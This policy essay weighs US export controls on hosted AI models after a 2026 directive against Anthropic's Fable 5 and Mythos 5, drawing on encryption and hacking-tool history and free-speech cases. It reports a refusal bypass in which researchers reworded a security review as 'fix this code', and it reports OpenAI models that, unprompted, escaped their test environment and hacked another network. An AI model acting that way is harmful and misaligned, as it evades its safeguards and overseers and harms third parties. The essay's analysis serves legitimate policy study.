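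Supporters of the doctrine point out that most people use general-purpose tools lawfully, so a ban mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. In cybersecurity, they can add that attackers and defenders need the same abilities. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, described the disputed technique in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Defenders do this every day, but an attacker can also use such a script to learn how to break into unrepaired copies.

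Kapoor and Narayanan find a hopeful precedent in fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have found flaws faster than any human for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders adopted them and had some advantages, such as deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind caused harm, and that for a time 15-year-olds could knock large shopping websites offline.

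The last reason is about blame. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to criminalise posting any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. If a chemistry teacher and a terrorist's accomplice posted the same text, only the accomplice would be guilty.

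The doctrine allows the law to act before anyone gets hurt. An end-use control also targets misuse, but applies before it happens, as with the garden hose bound for a chemical-weapons plant.

Rules on how AI is used can also be burdensome. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill that would have required many businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Even a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write these documents, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. This is a good objection to requiring paperwork from lawful users, but not to laws against fraud or hacking.

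### The case for controlling the tool

Punishment deters people who expect to be caught. A Russian intelligence officer who attacks an American power company from Moscow has little reason to worry about an American prosecutor, and his own government may reward him. Many criminals who work from countries that won't extradite them have just as little to fear. An export control applies to the supplier, who is within the government's jurisdiction.

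Misuse can also be hard to recognise. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that a criminal and a security consultant might both ask a model how best to hack a particular network. A fraudulent email aimed at one person can look much like a marketing email. The model's provider sees the words but often not the context, and the police may not learn the context until after the money is gone.

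Some harm is also too severe for punishment to be an adequate answer. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment with MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that normally penalises molecules likely to be toxic. Two researchers reversed that setting, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 laptop, and got a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules. The program predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, which would have been a separate and difficult job. But if someone released such a chemical in a city, punishing them wouldn't help the victims.

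Governments control a few things even when the holder means well. An American laboratory needs approval to keep certain dangerous pathogens, even if it wants to develop a vaccine. Treaties restrict chemical weapons and many of their ingredients. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities can make sense for similar reasons if later measures won't work well enough, the possible harm is great, and the restriction can be targeted. They consider such restrictions blunt in most other cases.

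The analogy with pathogens has limits. Few people have a lawful reason to keep a deadly virus, and a government can register all of them, whereas hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Export rules for chemical weapons also mostly restrict the chemicals, not information about how toxic they are. Because a model supplies information, a government that followed this precedent might concentrate on controlling weapon ingredients rather than models.

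A model can cause harm without anyone misusing it. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration about a July incident in which OpenAI models, without being told to, escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. A law that punished only users would not have applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous tendencies can arise in training, where users can't detect them, and they would regulate the developer as a whole once it spends, for example, a billion dollars a year on AI research. The incident isn't an argument for export controls either, because the models were still being tested inside OpenAI and a ban on foreign customers would have made no difference.

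### How long could a restriction work?

Some advocates of controlling the tool want to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner discusses one such proposal, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build safeguards into models. Toner accepts most of their premises: that terrorists exist, that AI could make their attacks much easier, and that a single attack could be catastrophic.

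Controlling the tool is difficult because the cost of matching an old level of ability falls very quickly, even though each year's best model is more expensive to train than the last. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. If the same were true of nuclear weapons, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb would keep shrinking until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough, and the authorities would have to watch anyone with that much land.

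Toner would instead use the delay to prepare. The time between the first dangerous model and the first widely available one is an "adaptation buffer", in which hospitals can fix their computers and governments can stockpile protective equipment. On this view, a short restriction is worthwhile if someone uses the time well. The official who said in June that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own systems was making a similar argument. But the time may be short. According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, China's chip shortage and American efforts against distillation might delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by months, or a year at most.

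### Four questions about a model

Much of the disagreement is about how much a model adds to what attackers already have, how much of its use is harmful, and whether anyone can catch the misuse or undo the harm.

Hoefer contrasts two rules for restricting models. A government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do materially more than they could with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other tools offer the same thing. The broader rule would cover almost every leading model. It is also easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer worries that agencies will drift towards it for that reason.

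The evidence suggests that the Fable 5 bypass added little risk. The security specialists who signed the June open letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media, and Anthropic's comparison tests supported them. But Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that their organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, also said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. If he is right, Mythos 5 might meet a test of added risk that Fable 5 would not, and the two products deserved different treatment. Lutnick's letter treated them alike.

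Nobody has published the share of Fable 5's use that was harmful. It was surely tiny, since people use chatbots mostly for ordinary work, but that is not enough to rule out a ban. The decision should depend on the total harm compared with the total benefit, and the damage from one attack on a hospital can outweigh the benefit of many thousands of spreadsheets.

Hosted access makes misuse easier to catch. Unlike a hammer manufacturer, Anthropic can monitor how customers use its models, and it can close an account even when nobody can arrest the person behind it. It can't monitor or cut off someone who has the weights, so the argument for controlling the tool itself is much stronger for weights than for a chatbot.

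The last question also has a partly different answer for hosted models, because a provider can stop further harm by cutting off access, as Anthropic did when it took Fable 5 offline in an evening. After an attack, a company can repair its software and restore its files from a backup, but it can't make a foreign government forget stolen secrets, and nobody can bring back a patient who died because a hospital's computers failed. Hoefer's best argument for acting early is that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread. This is true of weights, but it is true of hosted access only if a rival has already distilled the model or an attacker has already got what they needed.

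### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million foreigners use a hosted model and each gets $200 of lawful benefit from it a year, or $200 million in total. Fifty of them use it for attacks that would otherwise be impossible, and each of the fifty costs victims $10 million, or $500 million in total.

The government can ban foreign access, which stops every attack but loses all the lawful benefit. Or it can rely on targeted enforcement, in which the provider monitors accounts and closes suspicious ones. Suppose targeted enforcement stops 30 per cent of the attacks and wrongly cuts off 1 per cent of lawful users.

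Now suppose a foreign rival offers the same capability. Nine in ten of the attackers who lose access carry out their attacks with the rival's model. Lawful users can switch too, but they lose half the benefit because switching is inconvenient and some don't trust the rival with their data.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Lawful benefit lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no rival | $500m | $200m | $300m |
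| Enforcement, no rival | $150m | $2m | $148m |
| Ban, with rival | $50m | $100m | −$50m |
| Enforcement, with rival | $15m | $1m | $14m |

Without a rival, the ban is better than enforcement, even though only one user in 20,000 is an attacker. Enforcement would be better if monitoring stopped more than about 60 per cent of the attacks. With a rival, the ban is worse than doing nothing. Enforcement also achieves much less, but it costs so little that it is still worth doing. The table slightly understates the benefit of enforcement, because an attacker in prison can't switch to a rival's model.

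Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for such cases, which in plain words is:

(harm from misuse ÷ value of lawful use) × (share of harm removed ÷ share of lawful value lost)

A result above 1 means that a measure does more good than harm. (The paper's text inverts the second fraction, but its equation requires this order.) Without a rival, the ban scores 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 and enforcement scores 2.5 × 30 = 75, yet the ban produces twice the net benefit of enforcement. The formula is good for rejecting measures that do more harm than good, but a measure that does little good can still score high if it does very little harm.

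One extreme attack can change the answer again. Suppose one of the fifty attacks would cause $10 billion of harm instead of $10 million. Even with a rival model on the market, the ban would prevent about $1.05 billion of harm on average and lose $100 million of lawful benefit, so it would easily beat enforcement. People who fear catastrophe can therefore support a restriction that most attackers would get around. But this estimate depends on the most dangerous attacker being as likely as the others to have no alternative, and someone capable of a $10 billion attack can probably find another model.

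### Between a ban and a prosecution

A provider can do a lot to prevent misuse without denying everyone access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists measures including training a model to refuse harmful requests, suppressing its dangerous abilities, limiting those abilities to vetted users and securing the weights against theft.

Refusals and filters are triggered by what a user asks for, so they also stop some defenders. The senators cited the company that OpenAI's models broke into, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. Moussouris thinks removing the ability that Amazon's researchers found would make the model worse at repairing software.

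Monitoring can be more precise because it covers behaviour over time. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers reduce access for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material, rather than judging users on a single answer. A provider would look more closely at someone who spent a week testing ways to avoid detection, but not at a student who asked one question about computer viruses. The paper also suggests that providers keep some details of the monitoring secret, since people can evade a system more easily if they know how it works, but this secrecy makes the monitoring harder for customers to challenge.

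Providers can also check customers' identities and compare them with lists such as the Entity List. These checks reduce honest customers' privacy, and a spy can evade them by using someone else's passport. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the directive to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it collects this data widely, it could comply with a future order by cutting off only foreigners. That would spare Americans, but it would also make such an order politically easier to issue. Blocking whole countries requires less personal data, but it mostly stops people who don't hide their location.

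Access for vetted users gives the strongest model to people with a good reason to have it. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and Commerce's partial exemption on 26 June worked similarly. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important free software may never get onto the list. Kapoor and Narayanan say Project Glasswing is important but not enough, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies also need help with their defences. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats this kind of resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risks.

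Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, supports combining these measures with government oversight, because no single safeguard is perfect and the realistic aim is to make misuse harder. But he warns that this makes private companies the gatekeepers. They have to judge users' intentions while competing for their business, and their commercial interests can conflict with security.

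### A control on what a model is for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tried a control based on use. On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on chips used to train AI models. Under this guidance, the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), a company may need a licence if it knows that a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance covers models trained for organisations headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China.

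The guidance applies to three activities:

- supplying advanced chips to a data centre or another party that will use them for such training,
- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will do so, and
- helping with such training, if the helper is a US person.

Suppose a data centre in Singapore rents chips to two Chinese customers. One is training a model to read X-rays, and the other is training one to pick targets for a military-intelligence unit. Under the guidance, only the second purpose would trigger a licence requirement, regardless of the model's size or name. The November 2026 rule on data centres may now require a licence for both if they use enough computing power.

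In practice, an end-use control can work like a ban on a country if the penalties are severe and the purpose is hard to check. A company can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask what its customer is doing, and BIS says it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they broke no rule. Miller & Chevalier considered the policy potentially broader than the restrictions on model weights that Commerce was dropping. BIS has warned data centres that Chinese customers might be training such models, so it might in some cases be able to argue that a data centre knew what those customers were doing, and a cautious data centre might refuse all Chinese customers.

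The guidance refers to section 744.22(a), under which the need for a licence depends on what the exporter knows. In June, Lutnick used the next paragraph, which lets BIS require a licence even if the exporter knows of no forbidden use. The guidance is also about training new models, so he had no ready-made way under it to stop a foreign spy from using a finished one. He could still have followed its approach by requiring Anthropic to cut off suspected military-intelligence users and report them.

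### What the June directive cost

The clearest individual case is Legion, the customer that sued. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada (The Next Web, 2026). Legion alleges that these developers' loss of access significantly affected its business.

Other customers had to find out whether they were using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, automated agents and sales software that might send requests to the models, especially if the software switched to the newest model automatically. A company could also face questions about foreign employees who had never logged in to Claude but used a tool that relied on it.

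The immediate loss was probably modest for most users. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. The senators were more worried that companies and allied governments might avoid American models if Washington could withdraw them without notice. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the directive. The rise shows at most what some investors expected, and the senators gave no figures for customers who had switched.

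For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Mythos 5, and for 18 days they needed one to use Fable 5. Nobody has published how many people this affected or what work it delayed. The loss may have been significant in the first few days, when the company was trying to fix the problem that led to the order.

Cyber defenders complained the most. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter by then. Some feared that developers would try to avoid a similar order by removing useful abilities, which could do more lasting damage than a short shutdown.

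There is some tension in the signatories' case. If weaker models could do the same work, defenders lost little when Fable 5 went offline, but if Fable 5 was much better, attackers also stood to gain more from it. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, criticised the letter for statements that "contradict each other" and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos. The signatories can reply that Fable 5 was better at repairing software in general, while the bypass exposed nothing new to attackers. But they also joked about how much security work it refused, so it can't have been an ideal tool for them.

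### What the government said it would gain

The administration wanted to keep the models' cyber abilities from "people who shouldn't have them", as quoted in Tom's Hardware. Officials also worried about China. A Chinese group with access to Mythos could try to copy it through distillation, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A complete shutdown blocks both kinds of access while it lasts, even for people who lied about who they were.

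It is much harder to show that the 18-day shutdown made anyone safer. On 2 July, Moussouris wrote that it had inconvenienced Chinese developers but had not slowed them down. She gave no measurement, but the claim is plausible, since those developers still had their own models and every other American model they could reach. The government has not named an attack that the order prevented. That isn't strong evidence against the order, because officials may have reasons to keep such a case secret, and attacks that never happened are hard to count.

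Senator Mark Warner doubted that security was the real motive. CyberScoop quoted him saying that the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Warner also signed the August letter, in which the senators accepted that officials may have had genuine security concerns. Officials could have been both hostile to Anthropic and worried about security, and a bad motive wouldn't make the bypass less dangerous.

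The best-documented gains came from the negotiations. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove. By the end, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the reported technique and had promised to share more information about later models. The ban gave Anthropic a strong reason to agree quickly. But the open letter's signatories had asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", as Defense One (2026) reported, and with a deadline of a few weeks, Anthropic might have produced the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. The bypass would have remained open in the meantime, a risk that was small by Anthropic's account of what it exposed but serious by Sacks's.

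## What did earlier controls on encryption and hacking software show?

Before it restricted Fable 5, the US government had tried at least twice to control general-purpose software as an item. From the early Cold War until 2000, it required licences to export strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In 2015 it proposed requiring licences to export tools for breaking into computers. Officials dropped most of the encryption controls and rewrote the hacking-tool rule before it took effect. The remaining rules for both depend heavily on who receives the software and how they intend to use it.

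### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, armed forces and governments bought almost all encryption, so the State Department licensed it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that an exporter needed approval for each product and each customer. Officials could refuse approval even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere.

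Controls on encryption became harder to defend once banks and other businesses needed it to protect messages between computers. Officials tried to separate military products from civilian ones by the strength of their encryption. But encryption strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a military secret.

The usual measure of strength was the length of the key. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that gave faster export approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, describes how a student at the Massachusetts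 Institute of Technology broke such a key on a single $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes:

2^40 ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days

The student needed only eight days. A 56-bit key would have taken up to 2,750 years at the same speed.

The council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Like the later threshold of 10^26 training operations for model weights, the limit gave exporters a number they could check. But a fixed number becomes outdated as computers improve, and by 1996 many people thought 40 bits were too weak for serious use.

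The limit also weakened security inside the United States, where the law allowed encryption of any strength. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops but offered a weaker version online, because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. To avoid export problems, another company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even those for checking users' identities, which the rules treated leniently.

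Even at their strictest, the encryption controls made some allowance for how a product would be used. Exporters could sell encryption products of any strength if they were only for banking or money transactions, and the State Department generally granted licences to American firms' foreign subsidiaries.

### From the State Department to Commerce

In November 1996, President Clinton arranged for most commercial encryption to move from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy outside the military and the encryption market's importance to the US economy.

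The move did not bring encryption fully under Commerce's normal rules. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign companies already sold a similar product. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, exempted encryption from that requirement because he said exports could do harm even if comparable products were available abroad. He also ordered officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not to treat it as "technology". Commerce would have to argue nearly the opposite about Fable 5, because it can restrict foreign users inside the United States from using a finished program only by calling the program technology.

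The government also used the controls to bargain with companies. During 1997 and 1998, it let them export products with 56-bit keys fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key, so that officials could read the messages. Diffie and Landau write that this policy collapsed before the two years were up. In September 1998 the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

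Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading abroad. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-aligned group, paid for part of the survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. But Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, had half the European market within four years, according to a government advisory committee's account cited in the survey.

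Free software was even harder to control. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. People could also add encryption to an open-source operating system that had left the United States without it.

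By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and lawsuits were challenging the controls on free-speech grounds. The administration announced it would change the regulations itself, which let it avoid new legislation and keep control of the details.

### What remains of the encryption controls

The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, describes the new rules, which took effect in January 2000. After a technical review, a company could export encryption of any strength to any non-government user outside the embargoed countries. It could ship 30 days after asking for the review, and had to report many of its sales afterwards. Governments could also buy "retail" products, meaning widely available ones that customers could not easily modify.

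Equipment for large communications networks did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems were the main target of American eavesdropping, so the government had kept its controls where they mattered most for intelligence gathering.

In October 2000, after the European Union relaxed its own rules, a further rule (Federal Register, 2000) removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for exports to the EU and eight other countries. The Commerce Department handled 1,094 applications for encryption licences in the 2000 financial year, 37 per cent fewer than the year before, and denied nine.

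The licence exception from 2000, called ENC, still exists, and guidance from BIS states that it has no "unexportable" level of encryption. An ordinary phone or browser can go almost anywhere. Under the text that BIS last updated in February 2025, *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, an exporter must still ask the bureau to classify some products, including:

- network equipment above certain speeds or sizes,
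- encryption source code that is not public,
- products customised for governments, and
- encryption products that can also attack or disrupt networks.

Exporters of these products must also report their sales twice a year, with some exemptions. A US company selling a network-attack tool of this kind to a private testing firm in Brazil can ship it 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless BIS objects, but it needs a licence to supply the Brazilian government. The licence exception that allows the private sale doesn't cover embargoed countries such as Cuba. In 2022 BIS also made the exception depend, for certain items, on what the exporter knows or has reason to know about their use (Global Compliance News, *BIS updates license exceptions related to cybersecurity items*, 2022).

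### Did the encryption controls buy time?

The best evidence that export controls slowed the spread of encryption comes from the National Research Council. Its committee wanted looser controls, but concluded that the existing ones had made a "nontrivial" difference to how fast people around the world adopted it. Most people used whatever encryption came built into their software. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls clearly limited what they could sell abroad. Few foreign companies had filled the gap. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

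Foreign specialist products were also often poor. The committee read the manuals for several and found one product that accepted a one-character key. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average by 1999. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, but they too wrote that the policy had "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years.

The committee qualified its finding. Major powers made their own encryption, so the controls could not stop them. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could buy it freely, so lack of interest probably explained part of the slow adoption abroad. There was also little civilian demand for much of the forty years. The scholarly history *A Milestone in Encryption Control* finds that by the early 1990s the controls were increasingly ineffective at stopping the spread of cryptography. This evidence is consistent with a policy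 that delayed mass use by some years but did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption.

The delay did harm. The committee heard about a break-in at a multinational's customer-support site in China, during which Chinese nationals apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site. The government also spent part of the 1990s promoting an encryption standard with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but hardly anyone adopted it.

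### Hacking tools and the people who defend against them

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of exporting countries (41 in 2015) that agree on common control lists and apply them through their own laws. In 2013 they added to the lists tools connected with "intrusion software", the programs for breaking into computers that ECCN 4E001.c refers to.

The controls on intrusion software were written to exclude the software itself, according to Wiggin's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software*. Otherwise, the victim of an attack might have needed a licence to email a sample of the software to a foreign security company. The controls instead covered systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software. But they also covered the technology for developing it, and a researcher who explains to a foreign company how someone could break into its product may be supplying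 that technology.

BIS proposed its version in May 2015, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. By default, BIS would have refused licences for rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, and for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It could also have asked applicants for their source code.

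The proposal expressly covered both penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them, and private research on vulnerabilities. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the wording was overbroad and vague, that the bureau's published clarifications had solved neither problem, and that the proposal would damage American cyber-defence companies (Bratus (2015)). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the rule went much further than Britain's and could cover fuzzing and reporting flaws (EFF (2015)).

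The campaign group Privacy International disagreed, arguing in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. But that reading relied on BIS's clarifications, and a researcher who faced penalties for a mistake had good reason to worry about the text of the rule itself.

BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposal. As it recounts in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the United States went back to its Wassenaar partners instead of amending the proposal. In December 2017, the Wassenaar members published three main changes. They limited the entries for equipment and software to "command and control" tools, a term that better describes what an attacker uses to direct a break-in. They also excluded technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond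 to cyber incidents, and products that only provide basic software updates.

BIS put the revised controls on its list in 2021, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). They took effect in March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, more than eight years after the original agreement. The exception covers most destinations, and its limits depend on the country, the type of user and the purpose. The table compares the 2015 proposal with the current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, for a company that wants to share the source code of a controlled hacking tool. (If the tool includes certain encryption features, the encryption rules apply instead.)

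| Recipient | 2015 proposal | Under ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Private security firm in Germany | Licence required | No licence |
| Bank in China | Licence required | No licence |
| Private software company in China | Licence required | Licence required, except to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents |
| Chinese government agency | Licence required | Licence required |
| Chinese engineer at a private US company in Ohio | Licence required | No licence |
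| Anyone the exporter knows will use it to break into computers without permission | Licence required | Licence required |

BIS expected the 2021 rule to have little impact on industry because its scope was so limited. That limited impact is good for defenders, but a rule that affects few exporters may also hinder few attackers.

The June directive looks severe by comparison. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could give its own foreign engineers or a German company access to a chatbot, while BIS lets American companies share purpose-built hacking tools with similar people without a licence. The government could answer that an ordinary hacking tool does only what it was designed to do, whereas a Mythos-class model can find new flaws by itself. That would justify stricter treatment for the model, but it does not explain why the restrictions should ignore the differences between users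 that BIS spent years working out.

### What carries over to AI models

Officials narrowed the encryption controls because strong encryption was becoming available everywhere and American companies were losing sales. They narrowed the hacking-tool proposal because it would have burdened the people who repair software. That concern applies directly to Fable 5, since the security specialists who signed the June open letter made much the same complaint as Bratus had. They also feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid trouble. One company had already done this when it stripped all the cryptography from its product.

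The first reason is weaker for a hosted model. A company that sold encryption on a disk could not take it back, and anyone with a copy abroad could make more. But Anthropic could cut off every Fable 5 user within hours. Critics of a control on a hosted model therefore can't rely on the argument that released software can't be recalled. They have to show that a rival offers the same ability, as Anthropic tried to do by testing a Chinese model on the same tasks.

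Anthropic's ability to monitor its customers would also make a rule based on purpose stricter for Anthropic than for the seller of a hacking tool, even if the wording were the same. If a rule like ACE covered its models, a suspicious record of requests might give Anthropic "reason to know" that someone was planning a break-in. The seller of a hacking tool may learn nothing about its customer after the sale.

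The evidence that export controls delayed the spread of encryption is harder to apply to AI. Intelligence agencies benefited whenever ordinary people's messages stayed unencrypted, so slowing mass adoption was useful even if the most capable targets used encryption anyway. Slowing the mass adoption of Fable 5 has no such benefit, because most of its users threaten nobody and a delay helps only if it affects attackers. It might well hold back low-skilled criminals, who depend on convenient products as most people did in the 1990s, but a foreign intelligence service is more likely to have an alternative.

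The controls on encryption had a second purpose, which may be the closest parallel to June 2026. The National Research Council's committee believed the government wanted licensing partly to monitor and influence what companies developed. Exporters had to reveal how their products worked and, for a time, promise key recovery. Commerce likewise lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic promised early access to future models. A licence requirement can give officials this influence even if it does little to stop the software from spreading.

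Open-weight models are much closer to encryption, because the developer can't recall the copies. In 2001 Commerce acknowledged that controls were easier to enforce on proprietary encryption than on open-source encryption, and its rules came to reflect this difference. A flowchart from BIS (2017) shows that publicly available encryption source code fell outside the EAR once someone had emailed the government a notice. BIS later dropped even the notice for most such code, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*.

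One person could write PGP from published methods, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips. Only a few organisations could therefore release an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, so a government has a better chance of delaying the first one than it ever had with encryption. Some of these organisations are in China, and an American licence requirement for weights would not stop them from publishing.

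## Does free-speech law limit export controls on a model?

In the United States, a rule against publishing model weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A control on a hosted model such as Fable 5 could face one too, but the arguments would differ.

A challenger would have to show that the restriction affects speech. If it does, a judge must decide how strictly to examine the restriction. Rules that single out particular ideas or subjects usually get strict scrutiny, and few survive it. Rules that burden speech while pursuing another aim get intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than it needs to.

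A licence requirement may also be a prior restraint, which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a licensing scheme for speech must restrain it only for a short, fixed time, allow quick review by a court, and require the censor to go to court and prove its case.

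### Two professors and their encryption programs

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper about the method. It later dropped the requirement for the paper.

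On 6 May 1999, a federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, and they lacked the safeguards from the film case. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

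Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and gave no opinion on object code. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

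Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without one, but not an electronic copy if it contained the controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges consider what the code can do at a later step, when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them.

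Martin didn't decide whether the encryption rules met that test. Commerce had amended them after the argument, so he sent the case back to the trial court. *Junger* is still binding in four states, including Ohio. It is good authority that an AI developer's readable source code is speech, even if the code also does something dangerous, but it is harder to apply to weights.

### Files for printing a gun

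In 2012 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files that let people make working plastic guns with a 3D printer. The State Department told it that posting them might be an unlicensed export. When the company sued, the government argued that the files were the "functional equivalent" of weapons, because anyone with a suitable printer could use them to produce a gun automatically.

In 2016 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, refused to suspend the controls during the company's lawsuit, citing the public interest in keeping weapons data from foreign enemies. It did not decide the free-speech question and took "no position on the ultimate outcome" (quoted in National Law Review). In 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case, though five judges voted to. A dissent, reproduced by FindLaw, objected that the court had relied on "a mere assertion of a national security interest".

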